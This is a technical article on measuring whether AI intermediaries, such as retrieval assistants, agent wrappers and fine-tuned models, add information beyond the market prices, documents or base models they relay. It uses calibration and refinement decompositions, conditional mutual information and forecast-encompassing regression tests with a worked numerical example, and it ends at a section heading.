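# Measuring whether AI intermediaries add information beyond the sources they relay

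## What it means to add information to a source

An AI intermediary is a system that takes in an existing source, such as a market price, a set of documents or a general-purpose model, and passes on an answer or forecast based at least partly on it. The intermediary adds information if its output contains something about the world that the source did not. Otherwise, it only restates the source in a more convenient form. Users often cannot tell which of the two it has done, and an accuracy score can indicate the wrong one.

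Three kinds of product fit the description especially well. A retrieval-augmented assistant answers a user's question by searching a collection of documents and passing what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Its source is the documents. An agent wrapper is software that gives a general-purpose model instructions and tools, and calls it repeatedly until a task is finished. Its source is that underlying model, called the base model. A fine-tuned product is a base model that a company has trained further on its own examples, and its source is the model before that training.

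Forecasting is the cleanest place to study the question because the source and the intermediary both produce a number, and the outcome later shows which number was better. For example, a forecasting system might read the price on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and return its own probability. If the source is a base model or a set of documents, someone must first turn it into a number. The source's number, fixed at a stated time, is the reference forecast. Getting one from a base model takes little more than asking it the same question without the wrapper. Documents are harder because they seldom contain a probability, so someone has to work out which one they support.

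### Ten questions, two intermediaries

Suppose a market prices a very large number of yes-or-no questions at 0.7, and 70% of them come true. Intermediary A copies the price. Intermediary B gives 0.5 to half of the questions, all of which come true, and 0.1 to the other half, of which 40% come true. The example uses a large number of questions because with only ten, B would get the same split one time in twelve by sorting them at random.

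The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with outcomes coded 1 or 0. Lower is better. The market scores 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the seven questions that come true and 0.7² = 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. A copies the market, so it also gets 0.21. B scores 0.25 on each of its first five questions, then 0.81 twice and 0.01 three times, for an average of 0.29. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is measured in nats, and lower is again better. The market averages 0.611 and B averages 0.839. A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference by dividing the forecaster's score by the reference's and subtracting the result from one. B's Brier skill score against the market is 1 − 0.29/0.21, or −0.38.

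The Brier score and the log score are both proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. So B is less accurate than the price, and the result can't be explained by a scoring rule that rewards misstating probabilities.

However, events to which B gives 0.5 always happen, and events to which it gives 0.1 happen 40% of the time. B's probabilities are badly off, but they separate the questions into a more likely half and a less likely half. The market price doesn't separate them, because it is 0.7 for every question.

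B lacks calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The market in the example is perfectly calibrated, but a forecast can be calibrated without being useful. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) point out in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* that a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but useless to anyone who already knows that frequency.

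The Brier score separates the two qualities exactly. It is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, a classic result that Foster and Hart (2026) give in *Proper Calibeating*. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often events given that forecast come true. For B it is (0.5² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.17. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among questions that get the same forecast. All the events in B's first group came true and 40% of those in its second did, so its refinement part is (0 + 0.4 × 0.6)/2 = 0.12. This is also the score B would get if someone replaced each forecast with the observed frequency, changing every 0.5 to 1.0 and every 0.1 to 0.4.

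| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part | Log score (nats) | Brier skill against the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, and A | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.839 | −0.38 |
| B, recalibrated | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.337 | 0.43 |

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split beyond squared error to any strictly proper score, and to events with more than two outcomes. Bröcker also expresses refinement as the outcome's uncertainty minus the forecast's resolution, which is the amount by which outcome frequencies differ from one forecast value to another. The market has no resolution on these questions, while B has a resolution of 0.09 on the Brier scale and 0.274 on the log scale.

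### Independence given the source

Added information can be defined without using a score. Let Y be the outcome, S the source's forecast and M the intermediary's output. The intermediary adds no information if Y and M are independent given S, meaning that among questions to which the source gives the same forecast, the intermediary's output does not help predict which ones come true. Otherwise it adds some. A adds none, because its output is always 0.7 on questions priced at 0.7. B adds some, because among those same questions, the ones it puts at 0.5 come true more often than the ones it puts at 0.1.

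*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses this condition to test whether human experts contribute anything that an algorithm could not get from its own data. It shows with a small model why accuracy cannot answer the question. In the model, the outcome is X + U plus noise, and the algorithm sees only X while the expert sees both. The algorithm uses X well, but the expert responds only to whether X and U are positive or negative. For some ordinary distributions, the algorithm predicts much better than the expert, even with the expert's predictions rescaled to fit as well as possible. The expert still has the sign of U, which the algorithm has no way to get.

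Their test pairs cases that look alike on the data available to the algorithm, swaps the expert's two predictions within each pair on the toss of a coin, recomputes the loss, and repeats this many times. If the real predictions have a lower loss than nearly all of the shuffled ones, they fit the individual cases in a way that the data cannot explain. In the running example, every question has the same price, so any two questions can be paired. Swapping raises B's Brier score from 0.29 to about 0.35 and leaves A's at 0.21. The test does not depend on whether 0.29 is a good score.

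Alur and colleagues ran the test on emergency-room decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the physicians' decisions still helped predict which patients had, in hindsight, needed a hospital bed, after controlling for every input to the risk score. A hospital that had compared only the error rates might have automated the decision and lost the information the physicians added.

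Two related works adapt the idea. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) examines groups of cases that no algorithm in a given class can tell apart, and takes a large covariance between outcome and expert forecast within a group as evidence of added information. In the running example, that covariance is 0.06 for B and zero for A. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so a zero does not rule out added information. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies the shuffling test to college advisers, whose outputs are actions toward students. Because these actions may change the outcome, dependence is necessary for expertly targeted action but does not establish it. The same caution would apply to an AI agent whose actions may affect the outcome it predicts.

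Independence gives a yes or a no. Conditional mutual information gives an amount:

I(Y; M | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, M)

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the outcome. It equals the best average log score achievable with the information after the bar. That score is 0.611 nats given the price alone and 0.337 nats given the price and B's output. The difference, 0.274 nats, is B's added information, about 45% of the uncertainty that the price left open. For A the difference is zero. B's added information equals its resolution on the log scale here because the price is the same for every question. When the price varies, added information is the average of the gains at each price.

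With a perfect record of B's past behaviour, a user could use B's forecasts to gain 0.274 nats over the price. A user who simply replaces the price with B's raw forecasts loses 0.228 nats. These results are compatible, but a product comparison that reports only one of them will mislead some readers.

### What processing the source cannot do

Suppose an intermediary uses only its source and, possibly, random numbers unrelated to the outcome. However it transforms the source, its output is independent of the outcome given the source, so I(Y; M | S) is zero. By the data-processing inequality, the output then cannot carry more information about the outcome than the source does. This holds whether the intermediary is a one-line formula or the largest language model.

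Such an intermediary can still improve its score. If the market in the example instead prices all ten questions at 0.9 and seven come true, its Brier score is 0.25. An intermediary that subtracts 0.2 from every price scores 0.21, which is a skill score of 0.16 against the market. The adjustment uses only the fact that the market's prices of 0.9 run too high, and no information about any individual question. This is one form of reframing, which is a change in the wording, format or calibration of a source that adds no information about the outcome. Whether people make better use of a reframed source is a separate empirical question.

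DeGroot and Fienberg prove that if a forecaster is not well calibrated, replacing each forecast with the observed frequency of the event when that forecast was given improves the score under every strictly proper rule and leaves the refinement part unchanged. They assume that the forecaster's record is known. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* shows that this assumption is unnecessary. A simple procedure can run alongside the forecaster and, each time, give the average outcome so far on occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, its Brier score will be no worse than the forecaster's refinement part. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration cannot reveal expertise, because anyone can make calibration error as small as they please. A better Brier score than the source's is therefore weak evidence that an intermediary adds information, until the source's forecasts have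 had the same correction.

Recalibration can also lose information if it maps two different forecasts to the same number. For example, changing both B's 0.5s and its 0.1s to 0.7 would make B perfectly calibrated but turn it into A. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) discusses this as grouping loss, the gap between the information available and the part that the calibrated forecast uses.

### What else an intermediary may bring

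The data-processing inequality applies to output made from the source alone, and few AI products meet that condition. A language model that reads a market price of 0.7 also draws on its training. Suppose the question is whether a regulator will approve a permit, and the training text covered twenty years of that regulator's decisions. The model's output may then depend on information that the price does not reflect. The examples a company uses to fine-tune a product can have the same effect. But this extra knowledge may be irrelevant to the outcome, or the market may have already priced it in, so a test is needed to show whether the output adds any information.

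An intermediary can also add information to a source by combining it with another source. Suppose the question is whether a supplier delivered late, and one document contains the deadline while another contains the delivery date. Neither document is enough to answer the question, but an assistant that reads both can answer it with certainty. The assistant adds a great deal of information relative to either document alone, but none relative to the two together.

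The job is harder with forecasts than with dates, because the obvious ways to pool them have defects. DeGroot and Fienberg consider choosing at random, each day, which of two well-calibrated forecasters to follow. The resulting forecasts are also well calibrated, but they can be more refined than one forecaster's only if the other's already were. Averaging can destroy calibration. If one calibrated forecaster is always right, giving 0 or 1, and another always gives 0.7, the averages are 0.35 and 0.85, but the events at 0.35 never happen and those at 0.85 always do. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) examines which more informative forecast one can generate and certify using only the observed behaviour of several experts' forecasts.

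Computation is the remaining way an intermediary could add information, but here Shannon's definition of information conflicts with common sense. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power one could decrypt it, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted text already contains everything in the plain text, and decryption adds nothing. But actual readers have limited computing power and may be unable to read the message until someone decrypts it for them.

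Usable information, or V-information, is defined relative to a particular user. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to that user. The V-entropy of an outcome given some input is the best average log score that any method in V can reach with that input. V-information is the improvement over the best score that methods in V can reach without the input. It equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method, but with a smaller V, processing the input can increase V-information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. A summary of a 400-page filing can therefore add usable information for a reader who has only ten minutes, even when every fact in the summary comes from the filing.

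Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the idea to information beyond a baseline, which is the form that matters for intermediaries. They were studying what the inner layers of language models encode about grammar. The usual method trained one simple predictor on a layer and another on plain word embeddings, which represent each word without its context, then subtracted the second predictor's performance from the first's. This goes wrong when the two inputs contain different information. Suppose a layer encoded the part of speech only for words that are ambiguous on their own. It would score worse than the baseline because most words are not ambiguous, even though it held exactly the information the baseline lacked. Hewitt and colleagues therefore compared the baseline plus the layer with the baseline alone.

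In ELMo, an early language model, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditioning on the baseline instead gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent drop between the layers. The two methods differ more for B. Subtracting the log scores makes B 0.228 nats worse than the market, but giving the predictor the market's price along with B's output produces a gain of 0.274 nats.

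These are averages, and extra information can make the forecast on a particular question worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative when measured case by case. The recalibrated B gives 0.4 to two questions in every ten that do come true, for which the market's 0.7 was the better forecast. B scores 0.56 nats worse than the market on each of these questions but makes up the loss on others.

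### The headline number or everything behind it

So far the source has been only a price, but a prediction market's web page usually shows more than that, and an intermediary may read all of it. Suppose each question has a discussion thread where traders post evidence, and B looks only at whether the thread links to an official announcement, giving 0.5 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. B still adds 0.274 nats beyond the price, but it adds exactly zero beyond the price and the thread together, because the thread determines its output.

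Both results are correct. The test that Alur and colleagues propose can condition on all the inputs available to an algorithm or only on the prediction that a particular algorithm made from them. Conditioning on the prediction shows whether the expert improves on that algorithm, while conditioning on the inputs shows whether the expert has information that no algorithm could have extracted from them. For a product, the right choice depends on what its buyer would do otherwise. If the buyer would only have glanced at the price, the price should be the reference. The whole page is needed to find out whether the product adds any information of its own.

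Usable information connects the two. B supplies 0.274 usable nats beyond the page to a user who never reads the threads, because there are too many or they are in Portuguese, but none to a user who reads them all and draws the right conclusions. A vendor can truthfully advertise the first figure and a critic can cite the second, and they may keep disagreeing unless each states the reference.

The same choice arises for products that do not forecast. The headline version of a base model is its single answer to the plain question, and the full version is everything it would produce under any prompt, with unlimited sampling. A wrapper that calls the model fifty times and takes the majority answer may well beat the single answer, but the model is its only input, so it adds only computation relative to the full version. A wrapper that also uses a search engine has a second input and can add information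 the model lacks. A retrieval-augmented assistant could be compared with at least three references: the top passage, all the passages it retrieved, and the entire collection.

A richer reference usually leaves the intermediary with less to add, though the late delivery is an exception. An intermediary that gives the delivery date adds almost nothing for a user who doesn't know the deadline, but once the reference includes the contract, the date is enough to determine whether the delivery was late.

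### Ranking forecasters for every decision

Most people use forecasts to decide what to do, and they act at different thresholds. An umbrella is worth carrying at a 30% chance of rain, while cancelling a wedding takes a higher chance. When is one forecaster better than another for everyone? The mathematician David Blackwell answered this question for statistical experiments in the early 1950s. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) sets out his theorem, that one experiment is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if adding noise to the first can produce the second.

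DeGroot and Fienberg applied the idea to forecasters. They call one forecaster sufficient for another if randomising the first one's forecasts can produce forecasts with the same statistical record as the second one's. Bröcker describes this as mimicry. The recalibrated B can mimic the market by replacing both its 1.0 and its 0.4 with 0.7, but the reverse is impossible because randomising a constant 0.7 cannot pick out the half of the questions that always come true. Among well-calibrated forecasters, one is sufficient for another exactly when it is at least as refined, and a more refined forecaster, roughly speaking, gives more probabilities close to 0 and 1.

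Many pairs of forecasters have no ranking that holds for every user, because one is better for people who act at low probabilities and the other for people who act at high ones. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) acknowledges that in medical classification, when neither system dominates, the better one depends on the threshold at which a doctor intervenes. An average score hides this dependence because each proper scoring rule weights the thresholds differently. Foster and Hart's 2026 paper gives an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters with equal refinement under the Brier score but unequal refinement under another proper rule.

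Blackwell's ordering also doesn't measure added information, because it compares two track records taken separately. For example, suppose two forecasters each have the record of the recalibrated B, and questions 1 to 7 of the ten come true. One forecaster gives 1.0 to questions 1 to 5 and 0.4 to the rest. The other gives 1.0 to questions 3 to 7 and 0.4 to the rest. Their records are identical, so each is sufficient for the other and Blackwell's ordering ranks them equally. But their forecasts together determine every outcome, because the questions that come true are exactly those to which at least one forecaster gives 1.0. Each forecaster therefore adds 0.337 nats to the other.

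According to DeGroot and Fienberg, an intermediary adds no information when the source is sufficient for the pair, source and intermediary together. This holds exactly when the frequency of the event given both forecasts equals its frequency given the source's forecast alone. For yes-or-no events, this is equivalent to conditional independence. A source that is sufficient for the pair is also sufficient for the intermediary, but they note that the converse can fail. Two separate track records, however long, therefore cannot show whether an intermediary adds anything, because the test requires both forecasts on the same questions.

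Blackwell's ordering is also limited for AI systems because it treats forecasts as if users had already corrected them, while most users take a probability at face value. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) drops that assumption. It defines the informativeness gap of one predictor over another as the most expected payoff a user who believes the stated probabilities could gain by following the first instead of the second, across all decision problems in which no action's payoff differs by more than one unit between the two outcomes. If both predictors are calibrated and the first has a gap of zero over the second, then the second dominates the first in Blackwell's sense. Unlike Blackwell's ordering, the gap measures how large a predictor's advantage is, and it is defined even when the predictors are not calibrated.

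Feng and colleagues show that the largest advantage across all decision problems always occurs in a problem with a single threshold, so the search only has to cover those problems. Suppose a user must either buy or sell one contract on each question at a fixed price, and the contract pays 1 if the event happens. If the price is just above 0.5, a user who trusts the market buys every time and gains 0.2 per question on average. A user who trusts B sells every time, because B never goes above 0.5, and loses 0.2. The market's advantage over B is therefore 0.40. If the price is just below 0.5, the user who trusts the market still gains 0.2, but the user who trusts B buys the safe half, sells the doubtful half and gains 0.3, so B's advantage over the market is 0.10. Recalibrating B raises its largest advantage over the market to 0.30, at a price of 0.7, and reduces the market's advantage over B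 to zero.

In those numbers, the informativeness gap favours the market four to one, even though B's raw forecasts contain strictly more information than the market's, which are constant. The name is a little unfortunate, because the gap mixes information with calibration. That is appropriate when a provider has to choose one predictor for users who will not correct it, but it makes the gap a poor guide to whether an intermediary has information that its source lacks.

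The informativeness gap does seem to help a provider choose between models, which is what it was designed for. Feng and colleagues had four inexpensive language models, since superseded, forecast rain and movements in the price of Bitcoin. On one rain question, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the better Brier score (0.232 against 0.252) and Qwen-Plus had a slightly better calibration error. The informativeness gap was 0.215 in Gemini's favour and 0.082 in Qwen's. On a Bitcoin question, GPT-4o mini and Gemini had nearly the same Brier score (0.283 and 0.284), but the gap was 0.118 in Gemini's favour and 0.042 in GPT-4o mini's. Strict dominance was rare, but in more than 80% of the 60 comparisons the smaller of the two gaps was about 0.05 or less, so a provider could usually pick one model without much regret.

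Several of the six standard recalibration methods tested made forecasts worse for users who take them at face value. After temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a model's log-odds by the same factor, the original forecasts beat the adjusted ones by more than 0.05 in nearly half of the cases. Temperature scaling is reversible, so it cannot have destroyed any information. The forecasts did worse because scaling moved them across the thresholds at which someone would act.

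## Encompassing tests: does the source make the intermediary redundant?

In 1969 Bates and Granger proposed combining two forecasts of the same quantity in a weighted average, with weights chosen to minimize its error. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the more than fifty years of research that followed. Calculating these weights for a source and an intermediary can show whether the intermediary adds anything to the source. If the best combination gives the intermediary no weight, the source encompasses the intermediary, and someone who already has the source can ignore it.

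### The best weight on the intermediary

Let g be the source's forecast, f the intermediary's and y the outcome. The disagreement between the forecasts is d = f − g, and the source's error is e = g − y. Giving the intermediary a weight of w produces the forecast g + wd, which has an error of e + wd and a mean squared error of

E[(e + wd)²] = E[e²] + 2wE[de] + w²E[d²]

This is a parabola in w. Its lowest point is at

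w* = −E[de] / E[d²]

and the error there is lower than the source's own by (E[de])² / E[d²]. The weight is positive if the intermediary tends to go above the source when the source is too low, and below it when the source is too high.

In the running example, B gives 0.5 on half of the questions, and all of those events happen. It gives 0.1 on the other half, and 40% of those happen. The market's price is always 0.7, so d is −0.2 on the first half and −0.6 on the second, and the market's error e is −0.3 when an event happens and 0.7 when it doesn't. The average of de is −0.06 and the average of d² is 0.2, so the best weight on B is 0.3. The combined forecasts are 0.64 on the first half and 0.52 on the second, and their Brier score is 0.192, against 0.21 for the market alone.

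The improvement of 0.018 is B's combination value, the reduction in error when a user combines the intermediary with the source instead of using the source alone. The replacement advantage is the reduction in error when the user replaces the source with the intermediary, so that w = 1. It equals (2w* − 1)E[d²], so replacing the source reduces the error only if the best weight, w*, is above one half. B's replacement advantage is −0.08, which means that replacing the source with B increases the error. Intermediary A copies the price, so d is always zero, no weight on A changes the forecast, and both quantities are zero.

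A Brier score of 0.192 is still far from the recalibrated B's 0.12, because B's forecasts average 0.3 while 70% of the events happen. Any weight on B therefore lowers the average forecast, and increasing the weight beyond 0.3 does more harm through B's low level than good through its sorting. A regression of the outcome on B's forecast f, with a free intercept and slope, avoids this by correcting the level. It gives 0.25 + 1.5f, which reproduces the recalibrated B exactly. Most of the improvement comes from correcting the level, since adding 0.4 to each of B's forecasts gives 0.9 and 0.5, which score 0.13.

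Leaving out the intercept can also make a useless intermediary look valuable. For example, the earlier intermediary only subtracted 0.2 from a market's inflated prices, so d is always −0.2. Because those prices average 0.2 too high, the best weight on the intermediary is 1, even though it adds no information and an intercept would make the same correction.

Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that least-squares regression can estimate these weights. According to Wang and colleagues, a regression with no constant and weights constrained to sum to one reproduces Bates and Granger's solution. Granger and Ramanathan preferred to include a constant and leave the weights unconstrained, whether or not the forecasts were biased.

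### Three regressions that can disagree

Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, compare three regressions that economists use to test for encompassing. All have the form

y = α + βg + γf + error

and in each of them the source is supposed to encompass the intermediary if γ is zero. The unrestricted regression, which the economists Ray Fair and Robert Shiller advocate, leaves α, β and γ free. The sum-to-one regression requires β = 1 − γ. Chong and Hendry's original version, from 1986, fixes β at 1.

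With V for variance and C for covariance, γ is zero under these conditions:

- Unrestricted: V(g)C(y,f) = C(g,f)C(y,g)
- Sum-to-one: V(g) − C(y,g) + C(y,f) − C(g,f) = 0
- Chong and Hendry: C(y,f) = C(g,f)

The conditions are equivalent if C(y,g) = V(g), which means that when the source's forecast is ten points higher, the event is on average ten points more frequent. If the source is overconfident or underconfident, the equality does not hold and the regressions can give different answers.

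For example, suppose an overconfident source gives a probability of 0.9 to half of the events and 0.1 to the other half, but 70% of the first half and 30% of the second happen. An intermediary makes a noisy copy of these forecasts. Three times in four, chosen at random, it gives 0.8 where the source gives 0.9 and 0.2 where the source gives 0.1. Otherwise it swaps the 0.8 and the 0.2. The copy adds no information to the source. The table shows the intermediary's weight in each regression, both for this source and for an underconfident one that gives 0.6 and 0.4 to events that happen 80% and 20% of the time.

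| Regression | Intermediary's weight, overconfident source | Intermediary's weight, underconfident source |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0 | 0 |
| Sum-to-one | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Chong and Hendry | −0.33 | 0.33 |

The unrestricted regression corrects the overconfident source by giving it a weight of 0.5. The sum-to-one regression can reduce the source's weight only by raising the intermediary's weight by the same amount. Chong and Hendry's regression can't reduce the source's weight, so it subtracts a third of the intermediary's noisy copy to cancel some of the overconfidence.

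Clements and Harvey found the same pattern in simulations. When the forecasts came from models fitted to the data, the three regressions agreed about encompassing. When the forecasts used a fixed formula and the source's formula omitted a relevant variable, the sum-to-one regression gave a redundant forecast a positive weight and Chong and Hendry's gave it a negative one. A language model's stated probabilities are more like the second case, because nobody has fitted them to the outcomes in question, so the unrestricted regression is the safest default. Its false-alarm rate was also unaffected when the models' parameters had to be estimated. With twice as many forecasts as observations for fitting the models, tests meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so about 14% of the time with the sum-to-one regression and 8% to 10% of the time with Chong and Hendry's.

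*Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann, 2020) uses a stricter definition, under which one forecast encompasses another if no combination in a chosen family has a lower expected loss than the first forecast alone. In the linear case, this requires γ = 0 and β = 1. A miscalibrated source fails that requirement even if the intermediary is pure noise, so the relevant condition for measuring added information is γ = 0 alone.

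The result of an encompassing test also depends on which combinations of the forecasts it allows. Suppose a source always gives 0.5, and an intermediary gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often. Events the intermediary puts at 0.5 always happen, while events it puts at 0.2 or 0.8 happen a quarter of the time. The intermediary is very informative, but all three regressions give it a weight of zero because its forecasts have no linear relationship with the outcome. Encompassing within linear combinations is therefore a weaker condition than conditional independence, which requires that the intermediary's forecast add no information about the outcome once the source's forecast is known.

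### Changes, not levels, and no hindsight

Fair and Shiller (1987), in *Econometric Modeling as Information Aggregation*, used the unrestricted regression to compare forecasts of US economic output. They regressed the actual change in output on the changes that two models had forecast. If Y is the logarithm of real output and the forecasts look s quarters ahead, the regression is

Yₜ − Yₜ₋ₛ = α + β(forecast 1 − Yₜ₋ₛ) + γ(forecast 2 − Yₜ₋ₛ) + error

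The test uses changes rather than levels because output has a strong upward trend. Nearly any sensible forecast of next quarter's level is close to this quarter's known level, so a regression in levels would fit almost perfectly and give little evidence of which forecaster had anticipated the change. Trending series can also appear significantly related by accident, the problem named in the title of *Spurious Regression in Forecast-Encompassing Tests* (1995). Using changes would also make sense when testing an AI system that forecasts the level of a share index or a company's sales.

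Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, explain why they estimate a constant and don't require the weights to sum to one. If both forecasts are noise, both weights should be zero, which is impossible if they have to sum to one. Without a constant, noise forecasts would generally get nonzero weights because output grows on average.

Fair and Shiller also required every forecast to use only information available before the period it covered. A model with as many adjustable parameters as observations can reproduce the past perfectly, and would get a weight of one in the regression even if it forecast badly. They therefore re-estimated each model every quarter on the data up to that point. For Fair's own model, they used a version that existed in 1976, when their test period began.

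Their 1988 paper compared these models with a survey of professional forecasters and with two commercial services, DRI and WEFA, over 40 quarters. DRI's and WEFA's forecasts were too similar for the regression to show which one mattered. The survey had the most information about the next quarter, partly because its respondents answered later in the current quarter. This advantage wasn't obvious from the average errors. Four quarters ahead, however, forecasts from Fair's model added information to those from the survey and both services.

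Oddly, in forecasts of the next quarter, the two commercial services got significant negative weights when paired with the survey. Fair and Shiller show with an example that negative weights don't make the services bad forecasters. Suppose P is the best forecast from early-quarter news and Q is the adjustment that later news calls for. DRI forecasts P. Only a third of the survey's respondents use the later news, so the survey's average is P + Q/3. The best possible forecast is P + Q, which equals three times the survey's average minus twice DRI's forecast.

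In this example, DRI adds information to the survey's headline number by showing how much of the respondents' average reflects old information, but it adds nothing that the respondents don't already know. Clements and Harvey describe a related case, in which the source omits a variable correlated with one it uses. An intermediary can then get a nonzero weight even if its own input is unrelated to the omitted variable, provided that input is correlated with the variable the source uses. Most encompassing tests check only for positive weights, so they would miss an intermediary like DRI. A two-sided test is better for detecting any added information.

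### From a weight to a test

An estimated weight is almost never exactly zero, so a test has to establish whether chance could explain the difference from zero. Regression software prints a t-test for this. However, errors on yes-or-no questions never follow a normal distribution, and Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998) found in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* that the t-test is unreliable when forecast errors aren't normally distributed.

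Their alternative tests whether −E[de], the numerator of the best weight, is greater than zero. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set out the formulas, which amount to these steps:

1. For each of the T questions, compute c = (f − g)(y − g). This is positive if the intermediary moved away from the source in the direction of the outcome.
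2. Take the average of c.
3. Estimate the variance of c. If the forecasts look h periods ahead, errors in neighbouring periods overlap, so add twice the autocovariance of c at each lag up to h − 1. Let s be the square root of the result.
4. Divide the average by s and multiply by √(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T). For separate questions with no overlap, h is 1 and the multiplier is √(T − 1).
5. Compare the result with the upper tail of Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom.

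If 100 questions turn out in exactly the proportions of the running example, c averages 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the statistic is 2.49. The 5% threshold is 1.66, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the market encompasses B. This version has no constant, so B's low average counts against B. Clements and Harvey allow for bias by first subtracting the averages from the errors and disagreements. The average product of the two is still 0.06, but its standard deviation falls to 0.07 and the statistic rises to 8.6.

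Diebold and Mariano's test of equal accuracy, published in 1995, follows the same steps with a different quantity, (g − y)² − (f − y)². On the same 100 questions, this averages −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.42, and the statistic is −1.88, just short of the two-sided 5% threshold of ±1.98. An analyst who ran only this test would find the market slightly ahead but no significant difference in accuracy, and might discard B. With 200 questions in the same proportions, the equal-accuracy statistic is −2.67 and the encompassing statistic is 3.53. The market is then clearly more accurate than B, but combining it with B still clearly improves the forecast.

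The best weight, w*, explains how both can be true. Equal accuracy means w* is one half, because the parabola has the same height at w = 0 and w = 1, while encompassing means w* is zero. B's best weight is 0.3, which differs from both values.

The correction for overlap in the third step can fail in small samples, because the estimated variance may be negative. In the 2017 paper's simulations of the equal-accuracy test with forecasts six periods ahead, this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% with eight. The encompassing test had nearly the same problem. The paper recommends using Coroneo and Iacone's variance estimate instead for forecasts more than one step ahead. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu found that the equal-accuracy test can also lose power if the gap between two forecasters changes over time, which could easily happen if a vendor updates its model halfway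 through the evaluation.

### When one model contains the other

These tests assume that the two forecasts would still differ if the intermediary added nothing. This assumption fails when the intermediary's model contains the source's as a special case. For example, a system might start from the market price and add a correction based on recent news, with a coefficient it estimates from past questions. If the news is irrelevant, the true coefficient is zero and the system's forecast is the market price.

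Clark and McCracken (1999), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, worked out how the tests behave in this situation. If the extra variables are useless, the two models' forecasts differ only because of estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow. Both the average of c and its standard error then shrink toward zero, and their ratio doesn't follow a normal distribution.

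With one extra variable and as many forecasts as initial observations, the correct threshold for a one-sided 10% test is 0.955, not the 1.282 given by the normal distribution. An analyst who uses the normal threshold will miss real information too often. Clark and McCracken also propose a statistic that avoids dividing by a standard error close to zero. It equals the number of forecasts times the average of c, divided by the larger model's mean squared error. It has its own table of thresholds, and in their simulations it was the most powerful test in small samples.

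They tested whether unemployment helps to predict US inflation. Every encompassing test found a significant effect, but none of the tests of equal accuracy did. Their thresholds are for linear models that forecast one step ahead and re-estimate their coefficients as data arrive. If the modeller estimates the coefficients only once, the normal thresholds are valid for the standard encompassing tests in large samples. A product frozen for an evaluation is closer to that case.

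### Yes-or-no outcomes and the log-likelihood gain

A linear combination of probabilities can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by combining log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The encompassing regression becomes

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds(g) + γ × log-odds(f)

Here α and β recalibrate the source, so the intermediary gets no credit for a correction that these two coefficients could make.

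The log-likelihood gain is the improvement in the average log score from adding the intermediary's forecast, f, to a model that already contains the source's. An analyst fits the regression once without f and once with it, then subtracts the second log score from the first. In the running example the gain is 0.274 nats, which equals B's added information because B gives only two different forecasts and the regression can match the frequency for each. In general, the regression captures only the information that fits its formula. The gain is also easier to use than γ. In this example, every event in B's first group happens, so the best-fitting γ is infinite, but the gain is finite.

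Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a company that develops forecasting systems, uses this measure and corrects it for a bias. Adding a variable to a regression can't make the fit worse on the data used to estimate it, so even random numbers appear to help. If the intermediary adds nothing, 2N times the gain over N questions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. The expected gain is therefore about 1/(2N), or 0.01 nats with 50 questions and 0.001 with 500. The correction subtracts 1/(2N) from the measured gain, which matters when gains are small. It removed about three-quarters of the average gain Vaticinus Research had measured for language models.

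A second way to deal with the bias is to fit both regressions on half of the questions, measure the gain on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two gains. If the intermediary adds nothing, the average gain tends to be slightly negative, because an unnecessary coefficient makes predictions for new questions a little worse.

Neither γ nor the gain is precise enough to rank individual products on a typical benchmark. Vaticinus Research split the questions in each of 25 rounds of ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, into random halves and checked whether both halves ranked the models in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.22 for γ and 0.09 for the log-likelihood gain. The company therefore uses the gain only for groups of forecasters, where it can pool thousands of forecasts. γ is also less reliable when the intermediary has seen the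 source, because the two forecasts then move together and the regression can't easily separate their contributions.

### Why subtracting the source's score cannot change a ranking

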